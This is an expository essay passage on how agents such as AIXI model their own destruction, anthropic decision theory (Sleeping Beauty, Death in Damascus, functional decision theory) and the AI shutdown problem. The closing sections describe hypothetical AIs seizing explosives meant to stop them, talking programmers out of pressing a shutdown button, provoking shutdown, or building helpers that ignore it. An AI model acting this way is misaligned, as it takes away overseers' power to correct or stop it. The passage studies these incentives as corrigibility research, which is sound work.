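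When a reward of 0 is possible at every step, the worst that can follow a missing prediction is an endless series of zeros. This has the same value as death in the original model, so the two interpretations lead to the same behaviour. But in the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so if the agent takes the risk and the predictions stop, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter note that this raises the value of the risky policy above 2/3. The full sum is 4/3, which is more than the expected 1 from playing safe. An agent that treats the loss as ignorance will therefore choose the risky action, and if the loss was in fact a chance of death, it will probably die within a step or two.

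A clear advantage of the worst-case method is that shifting every reward by the same amount can't turn the agent from avoiding death to seeking it. If we subtract 3 from every reward, for example, the value of each policy falls by exactly 3, to −2 and −5/3, so the agent's preference stays the same. Wyeth and Hutter also show that worst-case values are easier to approximate by computation in some cases. But they don't think ignorance alone justifies pessimism, and they suggest looking for a well-founded way to redistribute the missing probability.

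AIXI's growing confidence is much less troubling on this interpretation, because its ignorance about the next percept is then what tends to 0, as it should for any good learner. But we can't determine from AIXI's mathematics which interpretation is right, because a program that accurately describes a world in which the agent dies can make exactly the same predictions as a program that merely gets stuck.

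### The anvil problem

On either interpretation, AIXI never appears in its own model of the world. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't think that the game is simulating him. Nothing that happens in the game can change how he thinks. But if engineers built a robot that approximated AIXI, its computer would be a physical object within its reach, and the robot could drop an anvil on it to see what happened. Researchers call this the anvil problem, and Fox's *Anvil Problem* relates it to AIXI's lack of a model of itself.

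AIXI doesn't have to believe that it would survive the anvil. In some of the programs it considers, the percepts stop as soon as the anvil hits the computer. It might give these programs a lot of weight, but it has no special reason to. For AIXI, "the percepts stop when something crushes that box" is the same kind of rule as "the percepts stop when the blue door opens". We would take the first rule much more seriously because we know that the robot's thinking happens in the box. AIXI could watch anvils crush a thousand other robots, but to learn about its own fate from them, it would still have to assume that it is like them, as the roulette player must when watching other people die.

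AIXI can't represent the fact that part of its environment does its thinking. It considers only environments whose probabilities a computer could approximate from below, getting ever closer without overshooting. AIXI's own choices are too hard to compute in this way, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about two agents. When one AIXI meets another, neither can have the true environment among its hypotheses.

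Much of this criticism came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) summarises the objections of Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Nate Soares. AIXI can't natively reason about its source code being changed by the environment. It also has unlimited computing power, whereas a real agent is smaller than the world that contains it and can't work out everything that happens there.

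In *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Soares discusses AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources. One could connect AIXItl's output to its own source code so that its actions could change the code. But the result would no longer be AIXItl, because AIXItl's calculations are based on the assumption that its actions don't change its code.

One of Soares's examples is a box that holds ten prizes and gives one to each agent. An agent could get all ten by cracking the box open, but this takes a very long calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argues that AIXI could never predict this loss, because its model of the world doesn't include the possibility that its own calculations heat it up. Wyeth replies that an agent that controls which calculations its hardware runs would soon learn what tends to happen after long ones.

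Wyeth thinks a better example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, the radiation flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it treats its future actions as choices it will make correctly. A robot that can't learn that the radiation makes it misbehave is unlikely to foresee what an anvil would do to it.

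### Code that the environment can rewrite

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code inside the environment. At each step the current code chooses an action and proposes the code for the next step, and the environment then returns the code that will actually run. This makes the agent mortal, because the environment can replace its code with something that no longer pursues its goals.

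Their simplest agent values only survival, scoring 1 for every step at which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Suppose that whenever it takes a certain action, the environment deletes its code for one step and then restores it. The agent can see this gap in its history, so unlike Anna it has evidence of having been gone. Ring and Orseau argue that it will eventually stop taking the action. If the action later becomes harmless, the agent will never find out, just as the timid mice never found out whether longer visits to the object were safe.

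Ring and Orseau also consider agents that can control their own percepts through what they call a delusion box. An agent that wants reward will set the box to show it the maximum reward at every step. If the agent is immortal, it needs to do nothing more. But if the environment can rewrite its code, the new code might set the box differently, so the agent has to protect itself to keep receiving the maximum reward. In one special case, the only possible replacement is a simple program that always sets the reward to 0. A reward-seeking agent that knows its environment then behaves exactly like the agent that cares only about survival.

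By contrast, an agent that seeks knowledge has little use for the delusion box, because it can't learn anything about the world from it. The agent still has a reason to protect its code, since it has to remain intelligent to keep learning. But it won't always put survival first, because surviving doesn't guarantee that it will learn anything.

Ring and Orseau's agents can represent the loss of their own code, which AIXI can't. But an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code the environment returns, and nothing can damage that computer. The model therefore covers a virus that rewrites the agent or a fault that erases it, but not an anvil that smashes the processor. Orseau and Ring went further in a later paper. In its most extreme model, the agent is just some of the bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems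 to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can tell us much about intelligence.

### Can AIXI learn that its hardware matters?

Wyeth's *Responses to All Criticisms of AIXI* argues that small changes to AIXI may be enough to deal with the anvil problem. For thousands of years people believed that their minds were separate from their bodies, yet they mostly managed not to destroy themselves, in large part because they felt pain. Engineers could likewise lower a robot's reward whenever it was about to damage itself. An earlier version of the paper claimed to rebut nearly all the criticisms of AIXI. Wyeth now calls that a drastic overstatement and thinks that many of them are roughly correct but not formal enough.

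This only protects the robot from dangers that somebody foresaw, and it doesn't change the underlying belief. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they know they have bodies.

A more ambitious proposal is hardened AIXI, which Wyeth developed with Hutter. At every step, this agent recalculates what it would have chosen at each earlier step and attributes any difference from its actual actions to the environment. The robot at the nuclear site could then learn that in certain rooms its arm doesn't do what it decided. Engineers could also interfere slightly with its computer while it watches, to teach it that small changes there alter its actions. It could then infer that crushing the computer would alter them permanently.

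The agent learns from damage that it survives, much as the roulette player could learn about her cartridges from the blanks. This might well keep the robot away from anvils. But hardened AIXI still can't represent that the box computes its decisions. It expects that the anvil would cut the connection between its decisions and its body, but that it would still be making decisions. This is closer to expecting permanent paralysis than death. The difference would matter if the agent expected to be well rewarded while paralysed.

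We can also try to let AIXI consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Benja Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor did this in 2015 with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can consult the same device. If both the agent and its possible environments can use the oracle, the agent is no longer harder to compute than the environments, so its hypotheses can include worlds with agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. Its main limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, which no physical agent has.

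Wyeth builds on it with self-reflective AIXI, which plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions the same way it predicts everything else. This agent can learn that it misbehaves in radioactive rooms, but it may fail to trust itself when it should. In one example, an agent that is an excellent swimmer wants to reach another island, but once in the water it could choose to sink. If it isn't sure it will choose to swim, it may never jump in, so it never discovers that it would have swum. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with nearly complete trust in itself would do nearly as well as possible, but has since marked the theorem as broken.

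### Asking whether the universe is running you

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, think the problem starts with treating the agent as separate from the world. An agent like AIXI takes its own existence as an axiom, so if a theory such as evolution explains that existence, the agent can't count this in the theory's favour. Pust would say this is correct, but Kosoy and Appel consider it a defect, because accepting evolution lets an agent predict other things, such as bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics.

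Their alternative begins with the universe and asks which computations it runs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates this with the product 7 × 9. If somebody in the universe works it out, the universe's history is compatible with only one answer, 63. If nothing in the universe ever depends on the product, the history is also compatible with answers such as 16 or 42. So the universe has run a computation if its history is compatible with only one result. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform takes an agent's beliefs about physics and about what programs would output, and derives its beliefs about which programs the universe runs.

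For this to work, the agent must be completely unsure what a program would output, without assigning particular probabilities to the possible outputs. The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory makes this possible by having the agent use a set of probability distributions and prepare for the worst of them, as it does with the Choquet integral.

The agent is also a program, which takes a history of experiences as input and outputs an action. The theory therefore offers a natural account of death, in which an agent dies when the universe stops running its program on any longer history. This account doesn't need a missing percept, a special reward or an outside computer that nothing can damage. An agent could work out from physics that a certain box runs its program and that an anvil dropped on the box would stop it. It could also work out that the program would continue if another computer were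 running it with the same experiences.

This approach may also help with the belief that one is immune to danger. AIXI treats a hypothesis as simple if it is easy to describe in terms of AIXI's own percepts. It therefore gives too much credence to some odd hypotheses, such as that a constant of nature will double if every pixel in the agent's camera turns the same colour. "Nothing ever stops my percepts" is just as easy for AIXI to describe. A physicalist agent has to describe the same hypothesis as a set of physical laws that make an exception for one particular collection of matter. That is far more complicated, so the agent should give the hypothesis a much smaller prior. As with the roulette player, this makes the mistake rarer but doesn't rule it out.

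The original version of the theory also had an odd restriction that agents could never consider a universe worse for running more computations. Kosoy acknowledges that the destruction of the universe is then always the worst possible outcome, and that for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, nothing can be worse than death. If such an agent can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room, it may prefer either one to the other, but it can't consider either worse than having neither. Many people can easily imagine lives they would consider worse than death. AIXI has a similar limitation when its rewards can't be negative, but its designers can change the rewards, whereas this restriction came from the mathematics of the bridge transform.

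*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction by using a different bridge transform, which can represent definite knowledge that the universe is not running a certain program. The largest remaining gap is the lack of a theory of learning. Nobody had yet proved how quickly a physicalist agent would learn to act well, and even the planned guarantees would assume that nothing has corrupted its memory. Without such a theory, we can say what it would mean for the agent to die, but not how its estimate of the danger would change as it went on surviving.

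## How should an agent decide when its choice may destroy it?

A survivor who may face the danger again has to decide what to do as well as what to believe. Some decision theorists doubt that she should act on what her survival has taught her. They think she should follow the plan she would have made at the start, before she knew she would live.

### Updating or keeping to a plan

Suppose Anna has to use a machine once. It is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a dangerous machine kills its user half the time. If she survives, she may stop or use the machine again for a prize. Being alive at the end is worth 100 points to her, the prize is worth another 25, and dying is worth 0.

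If she updates on her survival, her credence that the machine is dangerous falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Her chance of dying in the second round is then 1/6. Using the machine again is worth 5/6 × 125, or about 104 points, so she should do it.

An updateless agent never revises its starting credences. It works out how well each possible policy would do on average from the start, and then carries out the best one. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, credit updateless decision theory to Wei Dai, who proposed it in 2009. Anna has two policies to compare:

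| Policy if she survives the first round | Safe machine | Dangerous machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Use it again | 125 | 31.25 | 78.1 |

The better policy is to use the machine again, which is also what she would choose by updating. The two methods agree because her second choice affects her score only if she survives the first round. If she dies in that round, she scores 0 under either policy. At the start, she has a 1/2 chance of having a safe machine and reaching the second round, and a 1/4 chance of having a dangerous one and reaching it. That gives odds of 2 to 1, the same as she would have after updating.

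An updateless agent therefore still takes its survival into account. If Anna survived but kept her credence in danger at 1/2, she would think the second round had a 1/4 chance of killing her, value it at about 94 points, and stop, which is the worse policy. An updateless policy also doesn't help the Russian roulette player who comes to believe she is immune, because it gives that hypothesis the same weight as updating does.

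This agreement requires that there be only one Anna and that what she would do in the second round not affect what happens in the first.

### When the survivors are copies

Suppose the ten agents from the earlier example are copies of one program, share a bank account and care only about its balance. As before, all ten survive if a fair coin lands heads, and the experimenter deletes nine at random if it lands tails. The experimenter then offers each remaining copy a bet that wins $1 if the coin landed heads and loses $50 if it landed tails. The copies run the same code on the same information, so they will all accept or all refuse.

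Before the toss, the program can see that accepting is a bad policy. It has an even chance of winning $10 and an even chance of losing $50, for an average loss of $20. After the toss, a copy that finds itself still running should have a credence of 10/11 in heads, both under SIA and by ordinary conditionalization. If it considers only its own bet, it expects

10/11 × $1 − 1/11 × $50 = −$3.64,

so it refuses, in line with the policy. But it may also reason that if it accepts, the other copies will accept too, so that heads would bring in $10:

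10/11 × $10 − 1/11 × $50 = +$4.55.

Now it accepts, against the policy it would have chosen at the start.

The two calculations follow different decision theories. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, and one copy's choice doesn't affect what the others choose. Evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence of, which matters here because one copy's choice is excellent evidence of what the others will do.

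The evidential copy has counted the number of copies twice. If the coin lands heads, ten survivors each take credit for the full $10, or $100 in all, but the experimenter pays out only $10. The credence of 10/11 already reflects that heads leaves ten times as many survivors. A copy can avoid the mistake by updating and counting only its own bet, or by keeping a credence of 1/2 and counting everyone's bets. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies how far the first method can be made to match the policy that is best in advance.

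Briggs showed that counting twice can lead to a certain loss. Her example uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, SIA gives her a credence of 1/3 in heads. The experimenters offer her one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes:

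| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bets on waking | −$19 | +$6 twice |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Sunday's bet is worth $1.50 to Beauty on average. If she follows evidential decision theory and accepts SIA, then when she wakes she expects to gain $1.67 from the second bet (2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19). So she accepts every bet and loses $2 however the coin landed.

### Why update anyway?

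*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) argues that an evidential decision theorist may still accept SIA. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the second bet, because by her Sunday credences the bets together lose money. If she can't, she faces a new decision on waking. She now thinks tails is more likely and knows that her choice settles what she does on both days. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to choose as though it were still Sunday.

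DiGiovanni also points out that Beauty is certain to lose money only because she reasons evidentially and cares about her winnings on both days. If she cared only about the money she won today, she would refuse the second bet and avoid the certain loss. So if the certain loss proved 1/3 was the wrong credence, the right credence would depend on what she cared about, and DiGiovanni finds that a bizarre way to form beliefs.

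Refusing to update doesn't always protect an evidential agent either. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) constructs a set of bets on which such an agent is certain to lose if it doesn't update as SIA requires. DiGiovanni explains that the bets work because Beauty's awakenings differ in some irrelevant detail, so she makes the same choice each time without being in exactly the same situation.

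DiGiovanni adds an example with ten people in a room. If a coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, they all do. Anyone in red may take a bet that wins, say, $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Beforehand, a person who plans to take the bet if given a red jacket has a 1 in 20 chance of winning $5 and a 1 in 2 chance of losing $1, an average loss of 25 cents. Someone who sees a red jacket, keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads and treats the other people's choices as unrelated will expect to gain $2 and take the bet. Someone who updates on seeing the jacket will have a credence of 1/11 in heads and refuse.

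This defence is convincing about belief but less so about action. If we ran the ten-copy experiment many times, 10 out of 11 surviving copies would exist because of heads, whatever bets they made. But copies that accept the $50 bet lose an average of $20 per toss, and a copy that never had the chance to commit can still work this out and refuse. DiGiovanni would presumably answer that the $20 figure assumes a 50% chance of tails, which the copy no longer believes. However, the ten copies share one bank account, so they all have an interest in counting the money in it only once.

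A commenter on DiGiovanni's post raises a different worry. Agents that expect such choices will rewrite themselves to stop updating, so hardly any agents will eventually update, which is strange if updating is correct. DiGiovanni replies that those agents will be bound by their predecessors' decisions, and that we have no such predecessors.

### Choosing without a credence

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, avoids double counting by not using credences about who or when one is. His agent uses only the ordinary probability of the coin, the fact that identical copies choose alike, and its own values. In his version of Sleeping Beauty, each time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she must decide how much to pay for it.

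If she cares about the total winnings of all her awakenings, then at a price of x she loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails, so she breaks even at £2/3. If she cares about the average winnings per awakening, she gains only 1 − x on tails and breaks even at £1/2. Her betting therefore matches SIA in the first case and SSA in the second. If she averages over a large number of other people as well, her break-even price rises to almost £2/3. Armstrong compares this to the way SSA's answers depend on the reference class.

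We can treat the ten copies in the same way. Suppose their bet still wins $1 on heads, but we vary the loss on tails. If they care about their total winnings, they should accept any loss below $10. If they care about the average among survivors, they should accept only losses below $1. The limit is $10 again if they average over all ten and count the deleted copies as winning nothing. So whether the dead belong in the reference class depends here on whose winnings the copies should average.

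Even selfish agents can disagree about how much to pay. Armstrong considers a version where the experimenters create one woman on heads and two on tails. One kind of selfish woman cares only about the person with her own body, so a world where only the other woman exists is worth nothing to her. She would pay up to £2/3. Another kind also identifies with whichever woman exists on heads, because that woman would have exactly the same mind. She would pay only up to £1/2.

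Armstrong also applies the method to the Doomsday argument. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving, and the total number of people who ever live will be 200 billion if it does and 100 billion if it doesn't. One coupon pays £1 if humanity survives, and another pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. Someone who cares about average welfare should value the second coupon one and a half times as much, because it can pay out even if humanity doesn't survive, when the population is smaller and £1 raises the average more. This person thinks survival is exactly as likely as heads, even though valuing the coupons this way makes them seem to expect doom.

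For agents that aren't identical, Armstrong's theory uses an assumption about how their choices are linked, which must come true if they all believe it. "We will choose the same" can meet this condition, but "We will choose differently" can't for two agents that reason alike, because both would act on it in the same way. Several assumptions may qualify, each better for a different agent, and Armstrong leaves open how the agents should bargain over them.

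For Anna, who has no copies, the two policies showed that the method gives the same answer as updating. But the method only determines what people should stake, and a geologist who wants to know how often supervolcanoes erupt still needs a credence.

### Death in Damascus

In Anna's gamble, her choice does not affect whether the machine is safe. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) describes a case in which the danger depends on a prediction of what the agent will do.

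A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, but Death finds him there the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. *Death in Damascus*, a web page that reproduces the passage, notes that Somerset Maugham told a version of the story in a play and that it is probably much older. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, which someone fills in weeks ahead using very reliable predictions. A person dies only if the book lists the city they are in.

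In the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) suppose that you value your life at $1,000, fleeing costs $1, and Death predicts your choice perfectly.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

If you are 90% sure that you will stay, you should be 90% sure that Death is in Damascus. Nothing you do now can move him, so under causal decision theory staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. This makes you lean towards fleeing, but the more you lean that way, the more likely it is that Death is in Aleppo, and staying then looks better. Each time you come close to a decision, you gain evidence that you should make the other one. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) calls this decision instability.

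Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce offer a fix based on Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation. You become slightly more confident that you will take the option that currently looks best, rather than choosing it immediately. You then value both options again and repeat this until your confidence stops changing. In this case, you end up 50.05% confident of staying, which makes both options worth $499.50. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Joyce thinks you may then choose either option, while Arntzenius thinks the theory covers only what you should believe.

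The figure of $499.50 is odd because you know you are going to die, so you will either get nothing or lose $1. Causal decision theory values each city as though Death might be in the other one, even though you know he will be wherever you go. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare this in *Functional Decision Theory* to believing that Death can predict everything about you except your final decision.

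A case of Arif Ahmed's makes the problem worse. Fleeing is now free, and for $1 you can choose your city by tossing a truly random coin, which Death can't predict. Without the coin you will certainly die, and with it you have an even chance of living. Yet if living is worth $1,000, causal decision theory values the coin at $499 and at least one of the two cities at $500 or more, so it recommends not buying the coin.

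Levinstein and Soares propose functional decision theory, under which you should choose as though you were setting the output of your own decision procedure. Death's prediction depends on that procedure too, so it changes with the output you consider. If your procedure output "flee", Death would be in Aleppo and you would die having spent $1, whereas if it output "stay", you would die for free. So you should stay, and if anyone sells a random coin, you should buy it.

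They also describe a case that they think defeats every standard version of causal decision theory. You can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you. Wherever Death is, you would do better in either city than on Olympus, so no standard causal theory allows the climb. But someone who climbs nets $500, while someone who picks a city gets nothing.

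Evidential decision theory gives the same answers in all these cases. Levinstein and Soares separate the theories with an example in which an honest blackmailer can predict a homeowner's behaviour. He sends her a letter only if her house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or if it has termites and she will refuse. Paying is good evidence that the house has no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends it. Functional decision theory doesn't, because her decision can't affect whether there are termites.

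Functional decision theory depends on saying what would happen if a fixed mathematical procedure gave a different output, and Soares and Levinstein admit that nobody has a full theory of this. Critics also dispute its standard of success. Suppose a predictor puts $1 million in one of two transparent boxes only for people she expects to leave the $1,000 in the other. Once you can see both sums, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the million. But people who would take only one box usually find the million there, and Yudkowsky and Soares count this as proof that they choose well. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, maintains that taking both is rational, even though people who do so usually leave with less.

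In a follow-up, *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni objects more generally to justifying a theory by starting from a verdict about what to do. That is a fair challenge to anyone who adopts functional decision theory because it recommends buying the coin. But causal decision theorists don't have an agreed answer to these cases either. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon says that how they should respond to pure instability is still an open problem.

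An AI Alignment Forum article, also called *Death in Damascus*, points out that an updateless agent would first ask how Death decides whom to warn. He can't warn everyone who is about to die, because some of them would flee and live. Suppose each city independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being deadly to you tomorrow, and Death warns you whenever the warning will come true. If your policy is to stay in Damascus, you die only when Damascus is deadly. If you instead flee when warned, you still die whenever Damascus is deadly, since Death keeps quiet if a warning would save you. You also die when only Aleppo is deadly, because his warning sends you there, so fleeing almost doubles your risk.

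Once you have heard the warning, you will die whatever you do, so if travel is free, an evidential agent who has updated on the warning has no reason to prefer either city. The best starting policy is still to stay. The two methods can lead to different choices here even without any copies, because how you would respond to a warning affects whether you get one.

### Acting as though nothing could stop you

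Designers may want an agent to disregard the chance that it will be destroyed, so that it has no reason to prevent its destruction. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines people who keep explosives next to an AI in case it turns against them. A capable AI would try to take control of the explosives. Armstrong suggests changing the AI's values, but not its beliefs, so that it doesn't care whether the explosives go off.

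His method picks out an event, such as a quantum measurement that sets off the explosives, and corrects the value of every outcome in which it happens:

new value = old value − average value if the event happens + average value if it doesn't.

The averages cover only worlds that share the same history up to the event. Suppose a robot's work is worth 100 points to it, but there is a 50% chance of an explosion that would leave it with 0. It could give up 20 points to disconnect the explosives before it starts.

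| | No trigger | Trigger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, original values | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Disconnects first, original values | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Works, corrected values | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Disconnects first, corrected values | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The robot disconnects the explosives under its original values but leaves them alone under the corrected ones. It still believes there is a 50% chance of an explosion, but it acts as though the chance were zero.

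Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call a related technique effective disbelief. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin will land tails, so it will bet on tails at any odds. Another knows that the coin may land heads, but its reward for heads is fixed whatever it bets, so it makes the same bets as the first. Similarly, Anna placed no value on money after her death, so she bet as if she were certain to live. In each case, we can't infer the agent's beliefs from its choices. Armstrong and O'Rourke apply effective disbelief only to events whose probability the agent can't influence.

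In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study a milder case, an agent with a shutdown button. They want the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, to avoid preventing or causing the press, to build other agents only if those agents will also obey the button, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to get right. Suppose the agent expects 100 points if it carries on, there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button, and the agent can talk them out of it by giving up 5 points. If shutting down earns 10, the agent expects 55 points if it leaves them alone and 95 if it talks them out of it. If shutting down earns 200, the agent may do harm on purpose so that they press the button. A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until the agent finds a way to earn 150 by carrying on.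 Armstrong's correction would adjust the reward automatically.

The timing of that adjustment matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version in which, once the agent reaches a situation where someone could press the button, it receives the points it expects to score there. If the agent expects 60 points in a room with a button and 100 elsewhere, it will avoid the room.

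Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements, and concluded that the problem was wide open. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), they proved that the designs they considered fail the requirement about building other agents. The robot's table shows why. Suppose the robot builds helpers, and connecting them to the shutdown button would lose it 1 point. It acts as though nobody will ever press the button, so it leaves them unconnected to keep the point. When someone does press the button, the robot stops and the helpers carry on. *Human Control* (2023) identifies the same weakness in indifferent agents, which don't prepare for a shutdown instruction and may build other agents that won't obey one.

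Researchers are still discussing the requirements. Nayebi (2026) restates the 2015 list as a starting point, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule that an agent must not cause its own shutdown. If an agent's actions would otherwise lead to a catastrophe, we may want it to encourage people to turn it off, and an agent indifferent to shutdown would have no reason to do so.
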